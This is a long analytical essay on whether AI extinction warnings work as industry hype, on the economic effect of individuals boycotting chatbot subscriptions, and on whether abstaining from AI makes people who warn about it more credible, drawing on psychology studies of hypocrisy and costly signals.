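A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that amplifies an industry's exaggerated claims. Vice applies the idea to AI and suggests that people who talk about technological doom are often selling something. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives a similar example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Zuckerberg offers investors. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling people's minds repeats the sales pitch for its advertising.

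A warning about what an AI model can do could plausibly also advertise it. A model that can help design a biological weapon is probably good at biology, so a drug company might want it. Critics who think that extinction warnings distract from present harms suspect that the warnings are meant to advertise AI.

However, some AI researchers once expected warnings to reduce their funding, so they evidently did not regard the warnings as free publicity. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a 2015 meeting that brought Hassabis and Sutskever together with Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. At the time, some people in the field felt threatened by those raising the alarm and worried that it would be "bad for funding". They may have misjudged investors, or been thinking of research grants, which universities and governments award more cautiously.

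OpenAI's history suggests that fear of AI attracted researchers more easily than it attracted investment. The founders used the non-profit's mission to recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. In its later account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI writes that it had to change its non-profit structure to raise the money it needed. Investors who had heard about AI's power still wanted a return. Altman's 2022 email also suggests that returns mattered to investors, because he expected them to avoid a new company if a similar model was already free.

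Share prices can rise around the time of a warning because of revenue news rather than the warning. The chipmaker Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, but a revenue forecast from six days earlier is enough to explain the milestone. Nvidia had forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, over 50% more than analysts expected, and its shares rose by about 24% the day after the forecast.

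An event study is the usual way to separate such influences. It estimates how a share normally moves with the market and looks for an unusual movement on the day of the news:

unusual return = R − (a + bM)

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and a and b are estimated from returns in the preceding months. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.5%. If it rises by 2% instead, the warning might explain the extra half a percentage point. The result would still be ambiguous, because a warning might raise both hopes of profit and fears of regulation, and these could cancel out. An experiment could test the effect more directly. Researchers could show venture capitalists the same description of an AI company, add a paragraph about catastrophic risk for a random half, and ask how much they would invest. If those who read the paragraph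 chose to invest more, that would be good evidence for criti-hype.

### Warnings and rivalry between states

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The United States built the bomb, and Germany never came close. Ministers who hear that AI could end the world might likewise conclude that they must have it before an enemy does.

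But the first American grant after Einstein and Szilard's warning was only $6,000, and the large programme began after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible. Technical evidence seems to have moved the government more than the warning did. Einstein and Szilard also asked for faster research, while most people who warn about AI ask for slower research.

AI rivalry likewise seems to owe much to the technology's visible achievements. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan came six years before the extinction statement. Yudkowsky might still bear some responsibility for the rivalry if DeepMind would not have survived without the investor he introduced, but that influence did not come from warning governments.

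Developers also encourage rivalry for reasons of their own. In its post about the dispute with Musk, OpenAI called it "critical" for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, a position that serves an American company that wants few restrictions. Hassabis helped to start the competition, but at a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event he described ferocious competition between companies on top of rivalry between states, and feared a "race to the bottom".

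Warnings have sometimes led governments to cooperate. The United States and China both signed the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit, which focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The declaration placed no binding limits on either country, so both could sign it and keep competing.

Governments may react differently depending on which part of a warning they believe. A minister who believes only that AI will be powerful has a reason to race to build it. If he also believes that nobody can control it, he gains nothing by building it first, although he may still not trust a rival to stop. Researchers could test this by giving one group of officials a text about AI's power, a second group the same text with a section on loss of control, and a third group nothing, and then asking all three about military spending on AI and about a treaty. Roniger's experiment with the public is suggestive, since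 her fear article raised support for a pause, but people can support a pause and still want their country to stay ahead of China.

### What the founding histories can establish

The record shows that warnings influenced OpenAI's founding. Altman recommended a book about the danger of AI before he proposed the company, and both he and Musk wrote that the danger was a reason to start it. For DeepMind, the record shows only that someone known for warning about AI made a useful introduction.

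Converting that influence into months or years requires guesses that nobody can check. If warnings raised the chance that OpenAI would exist by 20 to 80 percentage points, and OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by one to five years, the expected acceleration would be between about ten weeks (0.2 × 1 year) and four years (0.8 × 5 years). A net figure would also have to subtract the value of any extra care, and there is no agreed way to convert a board's veto or a safety team into years.

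Histories of how AI companies were founded also leave out the people whom warnings kept away from AI. A gifted student who read Bostrom in 2014 and decided not to build AI would have left little record of that decision. If many students did this, warnings may have slowed AI development in a way that isn't documented.

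## What one person's abstention does to a developer's revenue

People who would never have worked in AI can still refuse to buy it. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because she thinks AI is dangerous deprives the developer of a little revenue, whether or not her example influences anyone else.

*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a 2023 post, argues for boycotting large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It compares abstainers to vegans. Buying less meat now can't save an animal that is already dead, but it gives farmers less reason to raise animals later. Likewise, if fewer people pay for chatbots, developers have less reason to race each other to the next model, and researchers have more time to make AI safe. The post accepts that the first abstainers may have little or no effect. But the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020,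 and people who worry about AI risk are often the tech-savvy customers developers want most.

The post also recommends half-measures, such as using chatbots as little as possible. A supporter of PauseAI's aims proposes using only older models, to avoid creating demand for new ones. Neither helps much if the customer pays a flat fee. Someone who pays $20 a month and halves her use still pays $20, and she costs the company less to serve. If she switches to an older model, she also pays the same, and the developer can spend the money on a newer one.

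The proposals make more sense for customers who pay by use. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers who avoided new models would weaken the company's reason to release them. But a customer who always stays one generation behind still buys every model eventually, so she only delays her demand.

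### One subscription as a share of revenue

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 4.8 billionths of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Mills (2026) reported that revenue figure in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, correcting the figure of near $70 billion that unnamed sources had given in September 2026. The higher figure came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not.

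With the corrected figure, the share is

$240 / $50,000,000,000 = 0.0000000048

or 4.8 billionths. OpenAI takes in $240 about every 0.15 seconds. A million paying abstainers would remove $240 million a year, or 0.48% of revenue, compared with 0.34% on the old figure.

Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, so it can differ from what a company earns in a year. OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be $40 billion, and one subscription would be 6 billionths of that.

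If a million people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, it would be a very large campaign, but OpenAI would lose only 1% of its paying users. OpenAI told reporters in December that 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The company's quarterly revenue had risen from $6.7 billion to $10 billion over the summer. At that pace, its annualised revenue grew by about $145 million a day, so it would have replaced the revenue from a million lost subscribers in under two days.

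Growth then stopped. At the end of November the annualised figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The shortfall was roughly $12 billion, equivalent to 50 million subscriptions at $20 a month. People familiar with the matter blamed it largely on the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Disappointed customers seem to have cost OpenAI about fifty times as much revenue as a million people abstaining on principle would.

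### Whether one purchase can matter

Philosophers have long argued about whether a single purchase makes any difference, usually with meat as the example. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. If one customer stops buying chicken, the butcher will probably order the same number of crates. But there is a 1 in 25 chance that her purchase would have triggered the next order, in which case her refusal spares 25 chickens. The expected effect is

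p × V

where p is the chance that one purchase crosses a threshold and V is the size of the change when it does. Here it is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered chickens singly. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have all defended versions of this argument. It works equally well for large thresholds, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 10,000 chickens also comes to one chicken.

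Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this reasoning. Real supply chains have slack, since shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers keep stocks to absorb changes in demand. A single customer's chance of affecting production can therefore be far smaller than 1 in 25. If slack reduces that chance to 1 in 2,500, the expected effect of her refusal is a hundredth of a chicken.

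However, production does fall if enough people stop buying. If one customer's chance of triggering the fall is below average at today's level of demand, it must be above average at some other level. Slack therefore helps Budolfson's case only if the customer has reason to think demand isn't close to a threshold. If she has no idea where the thresholds are, the average chance is still her best estimate.

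*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) instead argues that if the slack is so large that everyone willing to abstain could do so without affecting production, the whole group is wasting its effort, as is the individual. An abstainer should therefore ask how many others are likely to join her and what a developer would do if it lost all of them.

Suppose OpenAI cancels a $1 billion training run each time its annual revenue falls by $1 billion, and nobody knows how close it is to the next cancellation. Cancelling one run takes about 4.2 million lost subscriptions, so each abstainer has a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering a cancellation. Multiplying that chance by $1 billion gives an average cut in training spending of $240, the same amount she withholds in a year. If Singer, Kagan and Norcross are right, her effect shouldn't be rounded down to zero, but on average it is still no larger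 than the amount she withholds.

Still, $240 could matter a great deal if the danger is large enough. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a year of OpenAI's revenue adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, and that the risk rises in proportion to revenue. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, and one subscriber's share is about 0.4. On those assumptions, paying for ChatGPT for a year would be a terrible thing to do. If slack made the effect a hundred times smaller, her share would be 0.004 deaths. Her payment could also reduce expected deaths if it helped a careful developer stay ahead of a reckless one. But someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility can't dismiss abstention just because one subscription is only 4.8 billionths of OpenAI's revenue.

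### Investors, businesses and money in the bank

In AI the slack is mostly money, and developers can raise more by selling shares. Some people who worry about AI therefore see no harm in paying for a chatbot. They argue that a subscription slightly raises the developer's share price, which benefits shareholders but does not change how much the developer spends on training.

OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors keep to that multiple, losing one subscriber reduces the company's value by an estimated $6,000. OpenAI sells 1.6% of itself to raise $20 billion, so after losing that subscriber its owners would have to give up about $96 more in shares, and the company would still have $20 billion to spend.

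Anthropic needs any one customer's money even less. According to the IPO prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

But investors do pay attention to revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI recently reduced its target valuation and the sum it was trying to raise, and was still struggling to find $20 billion. She suggests slowing revenue growth as one possible reason. So customers can make it harder for a developer to raise money, although this shortfall was in the billions. OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so it could continue at that rate for nearly three years without raising anything.

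Customers also affect how much a developer stands to gain from research. Investors who value a loss-making company at over a trillion dollars are betting on its future sales. If they expected fewer customers, they would have less reason to fund more capable models, however much cash the company already had. This is a better argument for abstaining than the idea that OpenAI needs the $240, but one cancellation changes investors' expectations very little.

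Business customers accounted for more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*) and account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's (Morningstar, *How Anthropic makes money*). Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). They spent an average of about $1.7 billion each, as much as nine million people would have paid over the same months at $20 a month. An employee who persuades a large company to buy less AI could therefore reduce a developer's revenue far more than she would by cancelling her own subscription.

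Losing customers also doesn't quickly reduce the number of chips a developer has. According to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion, and it must pay for those it can't cancel even if it doesn't use the computing power. A small loss of revenue would not change its plans. A large loss could seriously damage the company, because most of its customers pay by use while many of its costs are fixed. Slower growth than expected could strain its cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The philosophers disagree about this kind of threshold, and Anthropic, with $131.7 billion in reserve, does not seem to be near it.

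### Free users, full servers and rivals

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.1 billion of whom don't pay. OpenAI spends money on computing power to answer their questions and recovers some of it by showing them advertisements. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that advertising revenue reached an annualised $3 billion on the Monday after Thanksgiving, a busy day for online shopping, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier. OpenAI's finance chief warned against making too much of a single day. At that rate, advertising revenue would be about $2.70 a year for each non-paying user.

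If a free user costs more than that to serve, OpenAI's finances improve when he leaves. But OpenAI may also be able to train models on his conversations, it counts him in the user figures it shows to investors and advertisers, and he might subscribe one day. The overall effect of his leaving could therefore be positive or negative for OpenAI, but it is tiny either way.

A developer may also lose less than the subscription fee when a paying customer leaves. In April 2026 Anthropic did not have enough servers to meet demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When servers are full, someone else can use the capacity that an abstainer gives up. If that person pays by use, Anthropic may lose almost nothing. If that person already has a subscription and now waits less, Anthropic loses the abstainer's fee but has a happier customer.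 Developers also need computing power for research, so they could use the spare capacity to train the next model, which is the opposite of what the abstainer wanted.

This matters less when demand limits a developer more than server capacity does. OpenAI may have been in that position by November, because consumers and businesses had both increased their spending less than it expected.

An abstainer can also undo her effect on the industry's revenue by switching to a rival. If she moves a $20-a-month subscription from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI loses $240 a year but the industry's total revenue stays the same. Good substitutes are easy to find. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Switching still makes sense if she thinks one developer is more careful than another,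 but if she wants all of them to slow down, it achieves nothing unless she switches to a free model on her own computer. Even then, she adds to the number of people who depend on AI.

We can put these effects together in a rough formula for how much one abstainer reduces spending on more capable models in a year:

$240 × (1 − r) × (1 − s) × k

In this estimate, r is the share of the lost revenue that other customers replace, s is the share of the remainder that she pays to rivals instead, and k is the share of each dollar the industry loses that would have gone into building more capable models. If r is 0.3, s is zero and k is 0.2, she reduces spending on more capable models by about $34. If she moves half her own spending to a rival, the reduction is $17. If developers draw on their reserves instead of cutting research, so that k is only 0.01, the reduction is less than $2 even if she uses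 no AI at all. Nobody has measured r or k. The most important unknown is k, because it could plausibly be almost zero for a company with over $100 billion in hand.

### What the abstainer gives up

Abstaining can cost a person much more than it costs the developer. Suppose AI makes someone who earns $60,000 a year 3% more productive, and her pay reflects this. If she gives it up, she loses $1,800 in pay and saves $240 on the subscription, so she is $1,560 worse off. If her abstention reduces spending on more capable models by $34, each dollar of that reduction costs her about $46. She would probably achieve more by keeping the subscription and donating the $1,560 to a group campaigning for AI regulation.

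One commenter on the boycott post makes a similar point about veganism. Vegans lose few career opportunities. But if cooking meat were one of the best-paid jobs in the world, an opponent of meat might do more good by eating enough of it to stay good at the job and using her income to change the system. Another commenter expects at most 1 to 10% of people to join a boycott, and thinks those who join would be less able to work on AI safety.

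The post's answer to this was stronger in 2023, when few professions expected people to use chatbots. An applicant for a PhD place, for example, was not yet competing only with people who had used AI to improve their proposals. Now more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but how much a person loses by giving up chatbots varies a lot. A retired teacher who asks a chatbot for recipes can give it up easily, while a programmer might lose her job.

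People who warn about AI agents but abstain from using them may also misjudge what the agents can do, and opponents who use them daily will notice. Abstainers can read other people's tests, or try a free version for an hour a month, which gives the developer almost nothing. Safety researchers need much more access, since they can hardly study a model without running it. The boycott post accepts that AI may help people do useful work, but warns them about motivated reasoning. People who enjoy a new tool can easily convince themselves that their work requires it.

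### Refusing to take part

Some people would refuse to pay for AI even if they knew their refusal made no difference. Suppose the owner of a restaurant killed a family and went unpunished. Many people would stop eating there, and learning that the restaurant was full every night without them would not change their minds. They would object to giving him their money, whatever he did with it.

Many people would still avoid the restaurant owner if he had killed the family by driving recklessly, so the comparison can hold even if AI developers are at worst reckless, not malicious. A better objection is that the family is dead, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. The abstainer can reply that people are also right to condemn a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody. How seriously she takes the developers' recklessness depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe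 is, so her moral judgement still relies partly on a forecast.

How closely the harm is tied to the product may also matter. Producing a steak requires killing an animal, whereas a person can use today's chatbot without anyone building superintelligence. This makes paying for a chatbot look less bad than buying meat looks to a vegan. But developers say they intend to build more capable models, and a customer who knows this can't claim to be paying only for the current product.

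Complicity is also hard to avoid completely. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Someone who gives up Claude but shops at Amazon still gives money to one of Anthropic's main backers. Anthropic went public in November, so her pension fund may also own some of its shares. She can reasonably distinguish buying Claude from dealing with Anthropic's investors, as many vegans do when they shop at supermarkets that sell meat.

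## Whether abstaining makes a warner more believable

Some people who worry about AI argue for refusing a paid ChatGPT subscription because it starts conversations about the danger. A friend who hears that someone has decided not to subscribe will probably ask why, and may take her more seriously because she has given something up. People who make this argument add that animal rights campaigners are usually vegetarian or vegan and that some climate campaigners don't fly. Others reply that the public would sooner listen to thoughtful users of AI than to people who seem frightened of it.

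Activists often abstain, as the vegans and the campaigners who don't fly do, but that doesn't show that abstaining helps them persuade anyone. Many vegans would avoid meat even if nobody found out. Whether abstaining persuades other people depends on what they infer from it.

### What people can infer from a sacrifice

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an expensive act can convey information. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and anyone can claim to be able. But if able people find it easier to get a degree, the higher pay may be worth the effort to them and not to anyone else. Employers can then learn something from the degree even if the applicant learned nothing at university. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Applied to warnings, it separates sincere people from insincere ones if

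cost to a sincere person < value of being believed < cost to an insincere person

Abstaining from AI may not meet this condition. Suppose a reputation for sincerity earns a warner $5,000 a year in speaking fees and book sales. If giving up AI costs her $1,560 a year, as it does the worker earning $60,000 in the earlier example, an insincere warner would give it up too. She could also avoid that cost by using AI in secret.

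In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich wrote about how people decide which beliefs to adopt from others. He called conduct that fits a stated belief, and so makes it more convincing, a credibility-enhancing display. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues explain the idea with his example of a mushroom in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*. Anyone can say that a mushroom is edible, but someone who eats it almost certainly believes it, because she would poison herself if she were wrong.

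Refusing to use a chatbot is weaker evidence of sincerity than refusing to eat a mushroom one calls poisonous. Refusing the mushroom protects the warner if she is right, but cancelling a subscription hardly makes her safer from AI, because one customer makes so little difference to a developer. She can therefore sincerely believe that AI will kill everyone and keep paying for it. A closer equivalent would be a young warner who stops saving for retirement, which makes sense if she expects everyone to be dead by then and would be a very expensive way to fake the belief.

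### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a warner is sincere. He expects 20% of sincere warners to abstain from AI, and 2% of insincere ones. If he learns that she abstains, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she is sincere:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.81

His estimate rises from 30% to 81%. If he learns instead that she uses AI, he should calculate

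(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.26

so it falls only to 26%. He expected most sincere warners to use AI anyway, so her use tells him very little.

Now suppose he expects 90% of sincere warners to abstain. Seeing her use AI would lower his estimate to 4%, and seeing her abstain would raise it to 95%. How much credibility a warner loses by using AI therefore depends on how many sincere warners the audience expects to abstain. If abstention became the norm among people who warn about AI, and the public came to expect it, abstainers would become somewhat more believable, but safety researchers who need to use the models would lose almost all their credibility.

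The gain also depends on how sincere the warner already seemed. If an observer is 95% sure that a well-known campaigner means what he says, abstaining can add at most five percentage points. People whose motives the public doubts, such as the heads of AI companies, have the most to gain, but they can hardly give up their own products.

Even a sincere warner can be wrong. Suppose the observer would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if he knew she was sincere and 5% if he knew she wasn't. Before he learns anything about her conduct, his estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. Learning that she abstains raises it to about 17%. That would be a large effect for one fact about one person. But all these numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how people respond.

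### Solar panels in Connecticut

Between 2012 and 2015, 56 towns in Connecticut ran campaigns to persuade residents to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer organiser, usually a local official or someone else with many contacts. About a third of the organisers themselves installed panels through the campaign. Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that those organisers' towns had about 19 more installations than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 34.

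The organisers who installed panels may have been keener, or their towns may have had better installers. To deal with this, the researchers relied on whether the organiser's house was suitable for panels, which neither the organiser nor the installers could influence. This gave a larger estimate, of 27 extra installations. However, it can't separate the effect of sincerity from that of knowledge. An organiser who installs panels learns how the process works and can answer her neighbours' questions, whereas someone who abstains from AI has less experience of what she is talking about.

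The researchers also ran three online experiments, in which participants read about an organiser and his appeal. In the first, 200 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels. The average rating was 5.1 when the organiser had installed panels himself and 4.0 when he had not.

The second experiment is the most useful for judging abstention. Its 399 participants imagined overhearing what the organiser really thought. Their average willingness was 4.9 when he believed in panels but had not installed them, and 2.5 when he had installed them but privately doubted their benefits. So participants mainly used his conduct as a clue to his beliefs, and largely ignored it when they had a better clue. A warner who can show her sincerity in some other way may therefore gain little by abstaining.

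In the third experiment, 1,206 people read about less common habits, such as buying only used goods or wearing a face mask when ill. Organisers who practised what they recommended were again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment.

### Climate researchers who fly

Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy, began studying hypocrisy after an audience member at her talk on energy consumption asked whether she had flown there, Grist reported. With two colleagues, she ran two large online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher who advised them to use less energy. She concluded that advocates "need to be the change they wish to see", according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what* (2016).

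The surveys scored the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. In the version where an audience member asked about the researcher's home, a researcher with low energy use averaged 0.55 and one with high energy use 0.00. Buying carbon offsets reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it, according to Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop*. Some AI users similarly propose paying for a chatbot and giving at least as much to AI safety groups. If audiences treat these donations like offsets, donating would restore only part of a warner's credibility.

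*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested whether a large carbon footprint also reduces support for the policies a communicator recommends. In the study, 3,646 Americans read about a researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. The researcher then told a questioner that he had either a modest, efficient home or a large one with a high energy bill. His credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. For five of the policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he had the large home. For renewable energy it was only 0.07 points lower, which could be chance.

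Credibility therefore fell by about 22% of the scale's range, while support fell by only about 5%. The credibility figure may also be inflated, because one of the six statements in the score was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which is what the experiment changed. If agreement with that statement alone fell by three points out of five, the score would fall by 0.25, more than half of the observed difference.

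Before mentioning any policy, the researcher in these stories also told his audience to fly less and save energy at home, so the experiment can't show how believable an audience finds someone who asks only for a law. Most people who warn of extinction from AI want governments or developers to act and have never told the public to stop using chatbots.

Attari and her colleagues also found that people can recover lost credibility. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, respondents rated researchers who used to fly or waste energy but had since cut back about as credible as those with low footprints. If this holds for AI, a warner who quits ChatGPT after years of use would not have to hide that she used it.

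### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a bad act falsely implies that the hypocrite doesn't do it. In one study, 451 participants gave hypocrites an average rating of 32, lower than people who lied directly about their behaviour (36) and people who did the same thing but said nothing about it (45). In a later replication, 338 participants again rated both hypocrites and liars below those who said nothing, but the difference between hypocrites and liars was small enough to be due to chance.

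Warners can help themselves by admitting that they do what they condemn. Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes a further study of "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing without condemning it. Admitting to a different, equally serious fault did not help, because it left the false impression that they avoided what they condemned.

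So a warner who uses AI may lose little if she says so before anyone finds out, though how she says it may matter. An article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people who admit to moral nuance can fare even worse than hypocrites. The two findings may be compatible, because an honest hypocrite still condemns the act, whereas someone with a nuanced view says it is sometimes acceptable. If so, a warner would be safer saying "I use it, and I still want the law to stop the next one" than explaining at length which uses are justified.

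Experts are more vulnerable to a charge of hypocrisy. In experiments by Dong and co-authors (2021), participants judged hypocrisy more harshly in competent people because they thought it more deliberate and self-interested. They did so even when the person's competence was unrelated to the hypocrisy. A computer science professor who warns about AI and uses it may therefore face more suspicion than a retired teacher who does the same.

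### Why people resent the very virtuous

A person can also put others off by behaving too well. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) tested for both problems in one experiment. Participants read about Katherine Branner, either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour, who recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the usual one. The unsustainable Branner ate a lot of meat and had not got round to signing up for the plan. The moderate one had signed up, ate less meat than before and avoided flying when she could. The most sustainable one never flew, ate no meat or cheese and had one of the most efficient homes in the country.

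The table shows results from about 2,200 Americans. Credibility runs from −1 to +1, and interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

| Branner's role | Measure | Unsustainable | Moderate | Highly sustainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | Credibility | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Expert | Interest in the plan | 2.57 | 3.08 | 2.97 |
| Neighbour | Credibility | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Neighbour | Interest in the plan | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.95 |

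A moderate effort to live sustainably increased credibility as much as a greater effort did. The greater effort may have slightly reduced interest in the plan, although chance could explain that drop. Experts lost much more credibility than neighbours did by living unsustainably, which fits Dong's results.

For AI, a moderate abstainer might be someone who uses a chatbot for work but not for fun, or who refuses to pay for one. This may barely reduce a developer's revenue, but it could be enough to make her believable. However, the moderate Branner had signed up for the plan she was recommending, so an AI warner would have to work out what the equivalent is.

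Resentment of very virtuous people seems to come from a fear of their judgement. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous". The students saw little moral difference between vegetarians and other people, but expected vegetarians to see a difference about nine times as large. Students who most expected to be looked down on chose the most negative words.

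In a second study, 255 students rated vegetarians on several traits. Half of them first had to consider what vegetarians would think of their morals. This group rated vegetarians 0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, but was also slightly less supportive of eating meat. The difference in support for eating meat was only marginally significant, and the order of the questions might explain it. Still, it raises the possibility that a listener can dislike an abstainer and move towards her view at the same time. Similarly, readers in one experiment thought less of the activists behind a climate blockade but became more concerned about the climate.

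### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether people who warn about AI are more convincing if they don't use it. The studies of solar panels, flying and meat are the best available substitutes, but those cases differ from AI in several ways.

The first is that the behaviour in those studies directly caused or reduced the harm at issue. Flights emit carbon dioxide, and solar panels replace electricity from power stations that emit it. Using today's chatbots is less closely tied to the harm that extinction campaigners fear, so a campaigner who asks Claude for a recipe contradicts herself much less obviously than a vegan who eats a steak.

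Whether abstaining from AI makes a warner more believable depends on the warning. A campaigner against job losses who uses AI instead of hiring an illustrator for her leaflets is doing what she complains about. So is an opponent of data centres who generates videos for amusement. These campaigners should expect to lose more credibility by using AI than someone who warns about superintelligence.

Audiences may not draw such fine distinctions, though. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that in Attari's first surveys, people judged researchers more harshly for their energy use at home than for flying, although flying contributes far more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and her colleagues later suggested that people may excuse flights that seem necessary for work. Audiences might also excuse a safety researcher who tests a model for work more readily than one who asks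 it to plan her holiday, even if both uses do the same harm.

Abstention from AI is also usually invisible. Neighbours can see solar panels, and friends can see what a vegan eats, but nobody can see that someone did not open a chatbot. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's users don't pay for it, so a friend who knows that a warner has no subscription will not take this as a sacrifice. The warner has to tell people that she abstains, which can sound like a reproach, though probably less so if they asked first. She also can't prove it, and if someone later catches her using AI, she will have sent the kind of false signal that Jordan's participants disliked.

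People may also misread her reasons. Many people avoid AI because they find it useless or unpleasant, or are uneasy with new technology. In the worked example, suppose the observer expects 10% of insincere warners to avoid AI for reasons like these, instead of 2%. Learning that a warner abstains would then raise his estimate of the probability that she is sincere to only 46%, instead of 81%. Giving up flying is less likely to be misread, because most people like going on holiday and can see that it is a sacrifice.

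An abstainer may seem less competent because she lacks experience with AI, even as her abstention makes her seem more sincere. This would greatly reduce the credibility of a programmer who warns about AI agents, but it might matter little for a moral philosopher.

Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying whether the speaker uses AI daily and says nothing about it, uses it and admits it, or has given it up. They should measure perceived sincerity and competence separately, then support for a specific law. Detecting an effect on policy support as large as the one Attari and her colleagues found would take about 290 people per group. Researchers could also usefully vary whether the speaker asks for a law or asks the audience to stop using AI, because only the second request makes a speaker who uses AI an obvious hypocrite.

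### Developers as the audience

The people who run AI companies would probably learn less from abstention than the public would, because many of them already believe the warners are sincere. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement themselves, and someone else's refusal to use ChatGPT gives them no reason to think a pause would work. The hunger strikers outside DeepMind and Anthropic made a much larger sacrifice, and neither company visibly changed its conduct.

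Competence matters more to developers. METR's staff gained access to Anthropic's internal work because they know how to evaluate models, and evaluating models requires using them. An engineer who has spent the day working with an AI agent is likely to stop listening to a critic who describes the models of two years ago.

Developers' staff may also resent an abstainer more than the public does. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged a man who had refused to pick a suspect from a police line-up because the obvious choice was the only black man in it. Observers preferred him to someone who had done the task, but participants who had already accused the black suspect disliked the man who refused. People who build AI for a living have also already done what the abstainer refuses to do. If they react the same way, students and others who have not yet decided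 whether to work for a developer would respect an abstainer more than staff would.

Students could still influence a company by turning down its job offers, as the recruits in Amodei's account did. The company would mind losing someone it wanted to hire even if it doubted her reasons.

### Resigning and giving up shares

Some people who warn about AI have risked much more than a subscription. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked his OpenAI shares. An insincere critic would have little reason to do that unless he expected to gain more from fame.

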